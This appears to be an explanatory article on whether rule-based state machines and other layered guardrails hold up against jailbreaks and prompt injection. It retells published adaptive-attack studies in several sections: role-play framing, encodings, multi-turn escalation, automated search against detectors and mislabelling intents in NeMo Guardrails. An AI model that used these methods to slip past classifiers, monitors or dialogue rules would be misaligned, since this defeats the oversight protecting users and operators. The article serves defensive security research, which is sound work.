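# Can adversarial prompts bypass rule-based state machines in layered AI safety systems?

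## How a state machine around a language model works, and where it can fail

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies use such models to build chatbots, and also agents, in which the model can call tools to search a database, send an email or pay out money. Developers surround the model with safeguards, which may be instructions to the model, further models or ordinary program code. A rule-based state machine is ordinary code with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A shop might use one to make sure that no refund goes out before the customer has logged in. Security engineers often recommend such code over instructions. How well a state machine resists attack depends a good deal on the inputs it receives.

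### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make a system produce what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who diverts the model from its user's task by planting instructions in text it reads while working, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this as social engineering by a third party. Usage varies, however. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts jailbreaks among "direct prompting attacks" and also speaks of direct prompt injection by the user, while *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for attacks by users and by third parties. The distinction still matters in practice, because the likely attacker depends on the application. The user of an email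 assistant gains nothing by tricking it, so the danger comes from the people who write to her. At a refund desk, the customer may be the attacker, because he wants the money.

Both attacks work because the developer's instructions and everyone else's text reach the model through one channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with an old attack on websites, in which someone types a database command into a form and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which settle beforehand what is command and what is data, so the database never treats the form entry as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and David C concludes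 that developers may never be able to eliminate the vulnerability completely. OpenAI largely agrees, calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

The attacks have also become less crude. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of a 2025 attack email that reads like a colleague's follow-up on restructuring paperwork. The attack worked half the time in testing with one specific user request.

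### The usual layers

Protection starts in training, where developers show the model many attacks together with the response they want, often a refusal. The next layer is the system prompt, text that the developer places before the conversation to describe the model's job and limits. A sentence there such as "never refund more than the order total" is a prompt-level guardrail, a safety rule that the model receives as text and must itself follow. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, describe a customer with a damaged $149 order who demands $10,000, and they use that same sentence as an example of what does not solve the problem. They call system prompts "soft constraints", which an injection can bypass and which may behave differently after a model update.

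Many systems add classifiers, usually smaller models that check the main model's inputs or outputs for signs of an attack. An attacker then has to fool two models, which is harder, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee protection. OpenAI reports that input classifiers do not usually catch fully developed attacks. Recognising such an attack is about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

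The remaining layers can be ordinary code. Dialogue rules fix which topics and steps a conversation may contain. Checks on actions come last, after the model requests an action and before it takes effect. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes a "policy engine" that intercepts each tool call. It might block any purchase above $500 and require the user's confirmation for those between $100 and $500. This is an architecture-level guardrail, a safety rule that a component outside the model enforces regardless of what the model outputs. The term describes where a rule is enforced, not how reliable it is. A classifier that can block a message is also outside the main model, but an attacker may still fool it.

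### A refund assistant as a state machine

A state machine, in the strict sense of a deterministic finite automaton, consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ, a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q, a start state q₀, and a set of end states F. The transition function assigns a next state to every pair of state and symbol, and the next state depends only on that pair.

For example, the state machine for an assistant that handles a shop's refunds could have four states, START, IDENTIFIED, ELIGIBLE and REFUNDED, beginning in the first and ending in the last. The surrounding program sends it one of four symbols: *id_ok* when the customer has logged in, *order_ok* when the order qualifies for a refund, *pay* when the model calls the payment function, and *other* for everything else. The transition function is then a table of sixteen cells, one for each pair of state and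 symbol.

| Current state | id_ok | order_ok | pay | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | IDENTIFIED | START | START | START |
| IDENTIFIED | IDENTIFIED | ELIGIBLE | IDENTIFIED | IDENTIFIED |
| ELIGIBLE | ELIGIBLE | ELIGIBLE | REFUNDED | ELIGIBLE |
| REFUNDED | REFUNDED | REFUNDED | REFUNDED | REFUNDED |

Only one cell in the table leads into REFUNDED from another state, and the same is true of ELIGIBLE. So every path to REFUNDED includes a login, then a qualifying order, then a payment call. This holds for conversations of any length, and anyone can verify it by reading the table, whereas no comparable check exists for a system prompt.

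The customer types sentences, but the machine only takes symbols, so something has to decide whether *order_ok* is true. That test is the transition condition, which must hold before the machine changes state. There are two quite different ways to build it.

In version A the program takes the customer's account from the login session, reads the order date from the shop's database and sends *order_ok* if the date falls within the last thirty days. Nothing the customer writes can change that date. Even if the customer completely persuades the model, it can only call the payment function, and that call does nothing in the state IDENTIFIED. The program must look up only orders that belong to the logged-in account. Otherwise a customer could steer the model towards somebody else's order, a risk that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raise for a furniture shop's chatbot.

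Shops want to be reasonable about circumstances the database doesn't record, such as a parcel that arrived broken or a customer who spent the month in hospital. In version B, a model therefore reads the conversation and returns yes or no, and a yes sends *order_ok*. The model is an interpretation step, the component that turns free text into the label or fact on which a rule acts. The table is the same as in version A, so everything one could prove about it still holds. Those proofs are much less useful, though, because the customer's wording can now affect whether the condition is met.

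Suppose the model wrongly approves 2% of the requests it should reject, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Even if the model were wrong in only 0.2% of cases, the chance would be about 10%. Attack success rates therefore need careful reading, because the term can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals the attacker achieves within a stated number of attempts. In the first example, the rate is 2% per attempt but 64% when the attacker is allowed 50 attempts.

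The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a simplification. Sending the same message fifty times may well produce the same answer each time, while a customer who learns from each refusal should do better than the formula suggests. If the shop's code closes the case after three failed attempts, the chance of success drops to about 6%, at least for a customer who cannot simply open new accounts.

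Commercial tools support both versions. Google Cloud's *Flow-based agent basics*, part of the documentation for its chatbot builder Dialogflow CX, describes a conversation as a state machine whose states are "pages". An intent route, which is version B, fires when machine learning matches the user's words to example phrases supplied by the developer or to similar wordings. A condition route fires when a test on the session's status is true. This is version A if the tested value came from a database through a call to the developer's own server. But the session also stores values the user has typed, and a condition route that tests one of those applies exact code to the user's own claim.

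*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) describes a system that combines model replies with fixed rules. It puts a seven-state machine around several OpenAI models to answer questions about photonics. One model may reply only that a question is relevant or not relevant, and another rates the system's confidence. Those replies drive the transitions, while a plain counter caps searching at five rounds. The aim was to prevent invented facts and citations, so the evaluation gives no evidence about attackers, but the design shows how easily most of a state machine's transitions can depend on a model's replies.

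### Five points of failure

The interpretation step can err, as in version B, whether or not it uses a large model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture shop's topic classifier that gives a single yes or no for a whole message, so a customer who combines a question about sofas with an unrelated one may get both past it. Even string matching is a primitive interpretation step. The sample gateway of Saboo and Dong is fully deterministic code, yet it searches the text for suspicious phrases, and David C warns against relying on lists of such phrases because an attack has endless paraphrases. The damage a wrong label can do depends on the action it triggers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe an "action-selector", in which the model picks one of a few predefined actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order. An attacker may be able to make it pick the wrong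 action, but gains very little if every action is safe.

The model can write harmful text inside an allowed state, because the table controls when money moves but not what the model writes. In IDENTIFIED, the assistant might insult the customer or promise a refund that the machine will never issue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention the "screenshot attack", in which a user gets a company's chatbot to write something embarrassing and publishes the picture. Producing such text is the main purpose of jailbreaking a chatbot that only outputs text, and a state machine that controls only transitions does not prevent it. Fixed replies for each state would help, but the shop would lose most of the benefit of using a model. A milder remedy is to delete the customer's message from the model's input before the model writes its answer, which also removes any instructions in the message.

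The rules may permit a harmful path. None of the sixteen cells checks whether the order has already been refunded. If each new conversation begins in START, a customer can get two refunds for one order while meeting every condition and without any deceptive wording. Such mistakes are harder to see when harmless steps combine to cause harm. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant may only search for files and move them, but a prompt injection makes it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. Díaz and colleagues concede that a policy engine's rule may block a legitimate action or allow a harmful one in a context its writers did not foresee. For example, a user may want an assistant to send an email after reading a document, but an attacker can use the same sequence to steal the document's contents.

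An action or a data flow can fall outside the state machine's control. For example, if the assistant can also issue gift vouchers and the developer never connected that function to the table, it could follow the refund rules and still give money away as vouchers. Data can leak less visibly, for instance in the address of a link that the customer clicks or of an image that the chat window loads automatically. OpenAI says ChatGPT checks for information from the conversation being sent to a third party, then either asks the user or blocks the transmission. The general remedy is what computer security has long called a reference monitor, a small, tamper-proof component that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. Checking every action is difficult for agents, as it is for older software.

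Finally, an attacker can overload the guard or make it block everything. NIST lists such attacks on availability as a separate category. Looking up a cell in a table takes almost no time, so the weak spot is again any model that has to run before the lookup. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that attackers can stall model-based guards, and that a time limit then either lets unchecked actions through or turns legitimate users away. Attackers can exploit plain rules too. Under the three-attempt limit, someone who gets into a customer's account can use up her attempts. The relevant measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a safeguard flags or blocks. A guard that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

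### The claim that structure beats instructions

The case for state machines is that rules in code resist adversarial prompts better than instructions do. A prompt cannot change how a line of code compares two dates. But an instruction in the system prompt is part of the same input as the attacker's text, and the model's output depends on both. David C therefore advises developers to focus on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. OpenAI draws an analogy to human customer service, where a company expects callers to mislead its staff sometimes and so has the payment system cap refunds.

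This claim is comparative and weaker than a claim of immunity, which a formal proof rules out for any finite set of guardrails. Díaz and colleagues also argue that code is not enough, because rules lack context and can make an agent useless. Google therefore combines rules with trained defences. The claim is almost trivially true for version A of the refund assistant, as far as the wording of the request is concerned. There is more reason to doubt it for version B, where the rule in code acts on the output of a model that the attacker can send text to. Real systems contain many conditions of that kind.

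A static benchmark can hide the difference between the two versions. It is a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to the defence under test, so if the model in version B happens to catch them all, both versions get the same perfect score. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises his attempts according to how the particular defence works or responds, as researchers did when they retested twelve published defences. Against version B, he can keep rewording his story until the model accepts it. Rewording doesn't help against version A, so he has to look for a voucher function that somebody forgot to connect.

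## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who knew them

Researchers often test a new defence for language models on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve recent defences with methods adapted to each. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero for the majority. Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

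These results are clearly evidence against relying on instructions, training and classifiers as defences. Whether they are also evidence against state machines depends on what the twelve defences were.

### Where the twelve defences act

Three of the defences are prompt-level guardrails. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to concentrate on it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model is less likely to overlook the request. RPO, which targets jailbreaks, uses an optimisation program to find wording that protects against known attacks.

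Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on generated examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other two are meant to stop prompt injection. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain injections.

The remaining six sit outside the main model and are therefore architecture-level guardrails. Four of them (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. Data Sentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't return the key. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. MELON, which its developers call "provable" in their paper's title,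 runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call because it probably came from the text the agent read and not from the user.

MELON comes closest to a rule on actions, since ordinary code could compare its two lists of tool calls. But a model that has read the attacker's text produces both lists, which is the same weak point as in version B of the refund assistant. The successful attacks exploited this by making the model behave differently in the two runs, so the comparison found no matching calls.

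None of the twelve defences was a deterministic rule on actions that relied only on inputs the attacker could not alter. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a defence would have been bound to fail. They add that these defences suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. The study therefore does not show that every kind of guardrail breaks under adaptive attack.

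### How the attackers adapted

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores how well they worked, and uses the promising ones to update the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues assumed, as is standard in computer security, that the attacker knows the design of the defence and has plenty of computing power. They ran four versions of the loop.

The first version of the attack used gradients, which are calculations from the model's internals of which changes to the text would help. The researchers consider this method unreliable for language models and applied it only to RPO. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that had no safety training. This model received the methods section of the defence's paper, made five attempts per session, and improved over many sessions. The third was an evolutionary search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote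 earlier attempts and a critic model graded them from 1 to 10. When the target was a detector, the search also received the detector's confidence score. In the fourth, people wrote the attacks in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. The evolutionary search succeeded in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign. For the other seven defences, Nasr and colleagues give AgentDojo results that can be compared with results for no defence. The figures below are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent finishes, and the last column covers only the scenarios in which the search eventually succeeded.

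| Defence | Tasks completed | Success of static attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
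| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The two prompt-level guardrails made almost no difference to attackers, who needed about fourteen queries with them and thirteen without. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the number of tasks the agent completed by about half. Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially harm usefulness. That seems too strong for PromptGuard, at least with this model, because it lowered usefulness by only two percentage points, though it also stopped very few attacks.

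Static attacks failed completely against both MELON and PIGuard. They also had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, but the adaptive search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios.

Secrecy did not help MELON much either. On an agent running Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it. The contestants also did not know whether a defence was present, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. In the 29 scenarios tried by both, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the contestants, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. The best contestant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

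### What the attacks exploit

Role-play attacks exploit the fact that most requests for fiction are legitimate. A model that refused every crime story would be useless to crime novelists, so it has to distinguish requests where harmful content is incidental to the story from those where it is the point. The reinforcement-learning attacker arrived at a fictional frame when it attacked RPO.

The evolutionary search tried disguising harmful requests with encodings, other languages, misspellings and unusual document formats. A capable main model can often understand such text, while a small detector may not have been trained on harmful requests in that form. Other disguises leave the text readable and present the harmful action as a routine step that the user's task requires. Genuine documents contain many such steps, so a detector that flagged all such text would have a very high false positive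 rate.

Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their automated search produced. The search kept rewording old tricks, using each reply from the system to help identify which wording came closest to working.

Gradual escalation spreads an attack over a conversation. The attacker either begins with something harmless and moves towards the real goal in steps that don't look alarming individually, or asks for the parts of a forbidden answer separately and combines them afterwards. This exploits safeguards that judge each message alone. It may also exploit the model's tendency to continue in the direction a conversation has taken. Version A of the refund assistant has no such weakness.

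### One attempt against many

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes attack success rates for repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time in tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

If attempts were independent, the formula from the refund example would give a success rate of 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%, for ten attempts and about 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, so the attempts must be correlated. A simple explanation is that some goals are much harder than others. Suppose that 37% of the attacker's goals are impossible and that each attempt at the others works 7.5% of the time. The success rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63% for one, ten and a hundred attempts, almost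 exactly what Gray Swan measured. Three numbers are far too few to confirm this, and other mixtures of easy and hard goals would fit as well. But if something like it is true, an attacker who can choose his goal is a greater threat than the average suggests, because a hundred attempts at one of the easier goals would almost certainly include a success.

These attempts also came from a fixed collection. Expert testers wrote the attacks in a public contest, and Gray Swan picked those that worked on several models, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 (the safety report released with the model). Nobody revised the attacks based on Opus 4.5's replies. Anthropic expects determined attackers to do better if they have time to revise their attempts.

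The same card reports adaptive tests using Shade, a Gray Swan tool. In coding tasks with extended thinking, Shade's success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0.3% on one attempt to 10.0% within 200. For the older Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 17.7% to 70.0%. When Sonnet 4.5 operated a computer, Anthropic's additional safeguards cut the single-attempt rate by about a third, from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate within 200 attempts was 92.9% with the safeguards and 85.7% without. Those last two rates equal 13/14 and 12/14, so the increase may come from a single test case. Testing only first attempts would still have overstated the safeguards' protection against repeated attacks.

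Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that the later Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Newer models do much better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within fifteen attempts. These figures come from a different Gray Swan benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic's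 *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it covers, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Few developers publish enough for such comparisons. When VentureBeat compared the 2026 safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, only Anthropic's gave rates for repeated attempts.

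### Learning between attempts, and longer conversations

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured the difference between attempts from a fixed list and the same number of attempts by an attacker who learns. It has 21 scenarios in which one model does a job, such as assessing a supplier or reviewing a paper, and another tries to make it break a rule. The attacker sees all earlier replies and may revise its text for up to fifteen rounds. The defender starts afresh each time, as a chatbot does when a customer opens a new session.

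In the first round, attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within fifteen rounds, the rates rose to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the test stopped. Jain and colleagues then took three scenarios and hid the earlier attempts and replies from the attacker, but still allowed it fifteen attempts. The attacker won none of 36 contests, compared with 13 of 36 when it could see this history. The sample is small, but the result suggests that most of the gain came from learning rather than luck.

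The effect of a longer conversation is less predictable, and it does not always help the attacker. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember the earlier rounds too, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, presumably because a defender with a memory can notice that someone keeps asking for the same thing. A test that gives the defender no memory may therefore overestimate the danger to a system that has one.

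Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cisco researchers tested multi-turn jailbreaks in 2026 on fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and concluded that single-turn success rates do not reliably show what an adapting attacker can do. They used 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time, and 43.5% with its reasoning mode switched on. Multi-turn attacks usually succeeded more often than single prompts, but against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite they succeeded only 7.9% of the time, compared with 34.1% for single prompts.

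In Cisco's earlier study of eight models with publicly available weights, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that the multi-turn success rates ranged from about 26% for a small Google model to nearly 93%. All these figures are for models, and a product built on one of them may have further safety layers.

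### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Checking whether an attack succeeded can be easy when the target is an agent. AgentDojo runs a program that checks whether the agent carried out the injected task, such as sending a certain email. Even so, Nasr and colleagues needed human judges to settle some appeals from contestants. Judging whether a text is harmful is harder, and researchers usually leave it to another model. That judge has the same weaknesses as any other model, and an automated attacker that optimises for its score may fool the judge instead of the target. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence. For this reason, they checked all the successful attacks by hand.

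Fixed checks avoid that problem but still require decisions about what counts as a success. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in 945 contests. The count rises to 152 if it includes contests in which the defender quoted protected text while refusing. In some of the 108, a code reviewer approved a program that the attacker may first have repaired, and excluding the doubtful cases leaves 97. Jain and colleagues gave somewhat higher rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in their conference abstract. None of this changes the finding that later rounds matter, but a difference of two or three points between models in such a test means very little.

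In Anthropic's browser tests, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. These rates are shares of all the attacks the model encountered, so the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts gets through could be much higher.

The two measures diverged widely in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues. Fewer than 1% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting succeeded, yet somebody succeeded in every scenario in the comparison. The share of submissions that succeed is also a poor way to compare defences. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting and 28.8% against no defence. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model weaker, because contestants of varying skill could try each challenge as often as they liked, and they submitted again after succeeding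 to earn more points with shorter attacks.

### Is a breakable safeguard still worth having?

Defenders can reply that a safeguard that only delays attackers still has some value, and that most attackers have neither 800 queries nor a team of researchers. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They call detectors a useful but limited component, because detectors block unsophisticated attacks.

There is also evidence that a prompt-level guardrail can help against an attacker with a small budget. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the main part of a document over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. A forged message about a paper's review scores worked in 13 of 45 contests before the change and in none after it. But the paragraph did not address the weakness in a scenario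 about leaking a previous user's password, where attacks worked in 18 of 45 contests both before and after.

How much a safeguard hinders an attacker depends on how easily the attacker can try again. PIGuard increased the median number of queries from 13 to 46 in the tests with Gemini. Training had a similar effect, as the search needed 37 queries against MetaSecAlign and 14 against the Llama model it is based on. A few dozen extra queries make little difference to an automated attacker, but they could make the scheme unprofitable for a fraudster who must open a new account after every three refusals. Someone who attacks by email may get only one chance per victim and never see the agent's reply.

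A limit on attempts offers less protection when the attacker can practise on an identical system. If he can buy access to the same product, he can refine the attack on his own account and send only the finished version to the victim. To see how well this might work, Jain and colleagues replayed sequences of attacks that had already succeeded. The sequences succeeded again in 67% of trials against the same model and in 12% against a different one.

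The possible damage also matters. A shop may reasonably accept a safeguard that fails once in five hundred attempts if each failure costs it $149. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, agrees that training has made these attacks much harder to pull off. But even after 6,000 failed attempts, he would not deploy a system where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might still get through.

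## NeMo Guardrails: scripted dialogue rules compared with instructions

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, controls the course of a conversation with rules that developers write in a language called Colang. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked does this. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that sits between the user and the language model and applies the rules to each message. Developers can read the rules and change them without retraining the model. A rule might make a chatbot decline political questions or send mathematical ones to a calculation service.

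Rebedea and colleagues consider state machines poorly suited to flexible conversations, but their own design resembles one. A Colang script consists of flows, which are sequences of messages and events with optional branches, and the program tracks how far the conversation has got in each. (In some government and therapy chatbots, the states also track risk.) The main difference is that the refund machine accepts only four symbols, while in NeMo Guardrails a language model writes the symbol as a short phrase. By default, it can write any phrase, including one for which the developer has no rule.

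### One message from input to reply

NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* traces how a chatbot handles a user's message. The chatbot answers questions about a US employment report, and the user asks how many people were unemployed in March.

If the developer has enabled input checks, they run first and can pass on, alter or reject the user's message. In the 2023 version, a language model judged whether the message would make a model break its policies, and code acted on the yes-or-no answer. Developers can now also use specialised classifiers or lists of forbidden text patterns.

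Pattern lists are pure code, but they are easy to get around. Rob Geada of the software company Red Hat demonstrated this in *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026). His longer list caught three blatant attacks, missed all four subtler ones and blocked four harmless questions, including one about turning off a webcam filter. A small classifier from the company Protect AI judged 12 of the 13 prompts in the demonstration correctly, but the sample was tiny and no attacker was trying to evade the classifier. Nasr and colleagues got past a Protect AI detector and other commercial classifiers by altering the text of their attacks.

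After the input checks, the interpretation step labels what the user wants. An embedding model, a small neural network, turns the message into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Code uses these numbers to find the five most similar examples among those the developer has labelled. The main language model reads these examples and the conversation so far, then writes a label, in this case "ask about headline numbers". Rebedea and colleagues call such a label a canonical form, but "intent" is more common. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) says the toolkit's effectiveness depends closely on the search for similar examples.

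The program then looks for a flow that covers the intent. If the developer wrote one, code reads the next step from it. If not, the language model predicts the next step, using the five most similar flows as a guide. In NVIDIA's example, no written flow applies, so the model predicts this step too.

The next step may be a reply or an action, such as a database query. For a reply, the software searches the employment report for relevant passages and the model writes an answer. Such passages could contain a prompt injection if they came from a less trustworthy source. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, developers can add checks that filter retrieved text before the model reads it. They can also write the wording of a reply themselves.

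Output checks come last. NVIDIA's guide suggests a flow that obtains an accuracy score for every answer about the report. If the score is below 0.5, the program deletes the answer and tells the user that it doesn't know. The comparison with 0.5 is exact, but in the 2023 version a language model judged whether the evidence supported the answer. Version B of the refund assistant works the same way.

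| Step | What code does | What depends on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Matches text patterns, acts on verdicts | The verdict of a classifier or language model |
| Naming the intent | Looks up similar examples | The measure of similarity and the label |
| Choosing the next step | Follows a written flow | The choice of step when no flow applies |
| Running an action | Runs the developer's program | Anything the program asks a model |
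| Replying | Sends a fixed text | A newly written answer |
| Output check | Acts on verdicts | The verdict of a classifier or language model |

NeMo Guardrails can require a separate call to the language model to name the intent, choose a step and write the reply. In the 2023 version, these calls made a reply about three times as slow and expensive as one without the toolkit.

The code can also fail. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 fixed a bug that counted a safety model's unreadable answer as a pass, and another that reported a pass when the requested checks could not run.

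### Colang 2.0 and a second engine

Colang 2.0 gives developers more control over when the model may respond without a script. NVIDIA's *What's Changed* explains that in Colang 1.0, all flows are active by default, and defining a single user intent is enough to turn on the language model. In 2.0, the developer has to activate each flow, and the model continues a conversation on its own only if the developer activates that behavior too. Actions can also run in parallel, so input checks no longer have to wait for one another. Between turns, the program returns an explicit record of the conversation's state.

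However, Colang 2.0 also has a new operator that lets a model fill in parts of a script during the conversation. A script in 2.0 can be stricter than one in 1.0, or it can leave more to the model. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* still describes 2.0 as a beta version and 1.0 as the default.

A company can also use the toolkit without scripted dialogue. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes a second, faster engine that checks inputs, outputs and tool calls but runs no dialogue flows and stores nothing between turns. The toolkit's recommended entry point selects this engine automatically if a configuration contains only these checks and meets some technical conditions. So a product that uses NeMo Guardrails may or may not contain anything like a state machine.

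### When the intent is wrong

Suppose a bank wants its chatbot to stay out of politics, so the developer writes a flow that refuses every political question. The program chooses a flow based on how the model labels each question. A customer asks which party's tax plans would be best for her savings. If the model labels this as a question about savings, the program runs the savings flow instead of the refusal flow, and the model may well go on to compare the parties, even though the refusal flow contains no mistake.

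The wrong label may also match no flow, in which case, by default, the language model decides what happens next. An attacker can therefore get round the rule with any wording that keeps the model from writing the forbidden label. The refund machine is stricter because it stays in its current state when it receives a symbol for which that state has no transition.

Rebedea and colleagues measured how often models correctly identify the intent of harmless messages. They used 231 banking questions covering 77 intents and 226 small-talk messages covering 76. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was right 77% of the time on the banking questions and 89% on the small talk. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 38% and 44%, partly because it worded the labels differently. When the program also accepted labels similar to the right one, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the banking questions rose to 73%.

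Some of these errors did no harm. On the banking questions, text-davinci-003 chose the right next step 83% of the time, more often than it named the intent correctly, presumably because it could still make a sensible choice after writing an odd label.

These figures don't measure how often attacks succeed, and that rate could be higher or lower. Confusing two harmless banking questions counts as an error here, though it hardly matters for security. But the tests didn't include an attacker searching for wording that causes errors. Rebedea and colleagues did not measure how often an adaptive attacker can get a forbidden request labeled as something else, which a bank would need to know. Their models are also old, and current ones probably identify intents better.

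Rebedea and colleagues tested the input and output checks on 100 harmful prompts from a public collection and 100 harmless ones. Without the checks, text-davinci-003 blocked 24% of the harmful prompts. With both checks, it blocked 97%, along with 5% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo already blocked 93% of the harmful prompts without the checks and about 99% with both, which also blocked 2% of the harmless ones. These results are not evidence about scripted flows, because the benchmark was static and the checks were yes-or-no questions to a language model. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

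### An assistant for satellite images

*Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (Gao, Cumming and colleagues, 2026) compares safety instructions with a guard built on NeMo Guardrails, using an assistant for SkyWatch, which runs a satellite image platform. One model talks to users about what they need, and another writes the request to the image catalogue. The researchers ran the assistant with no guard, with safety instructions in the system prompt, and with the separate NeMo guard, which could intercept every message and reply.

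The attacker was also a language model. It tried to make the assistant do one of three things: send malformed or excessive requests to the catalogue, adopt an abusive tone or discuss a forbidden subject, or drift away from its task. For each goal, the researchers wrote four characters for the attacker to play, in successive versions. In the main versions, the attacker had five turns to escalate and could revise its approach after seeing the assistant's replies and its own scores.

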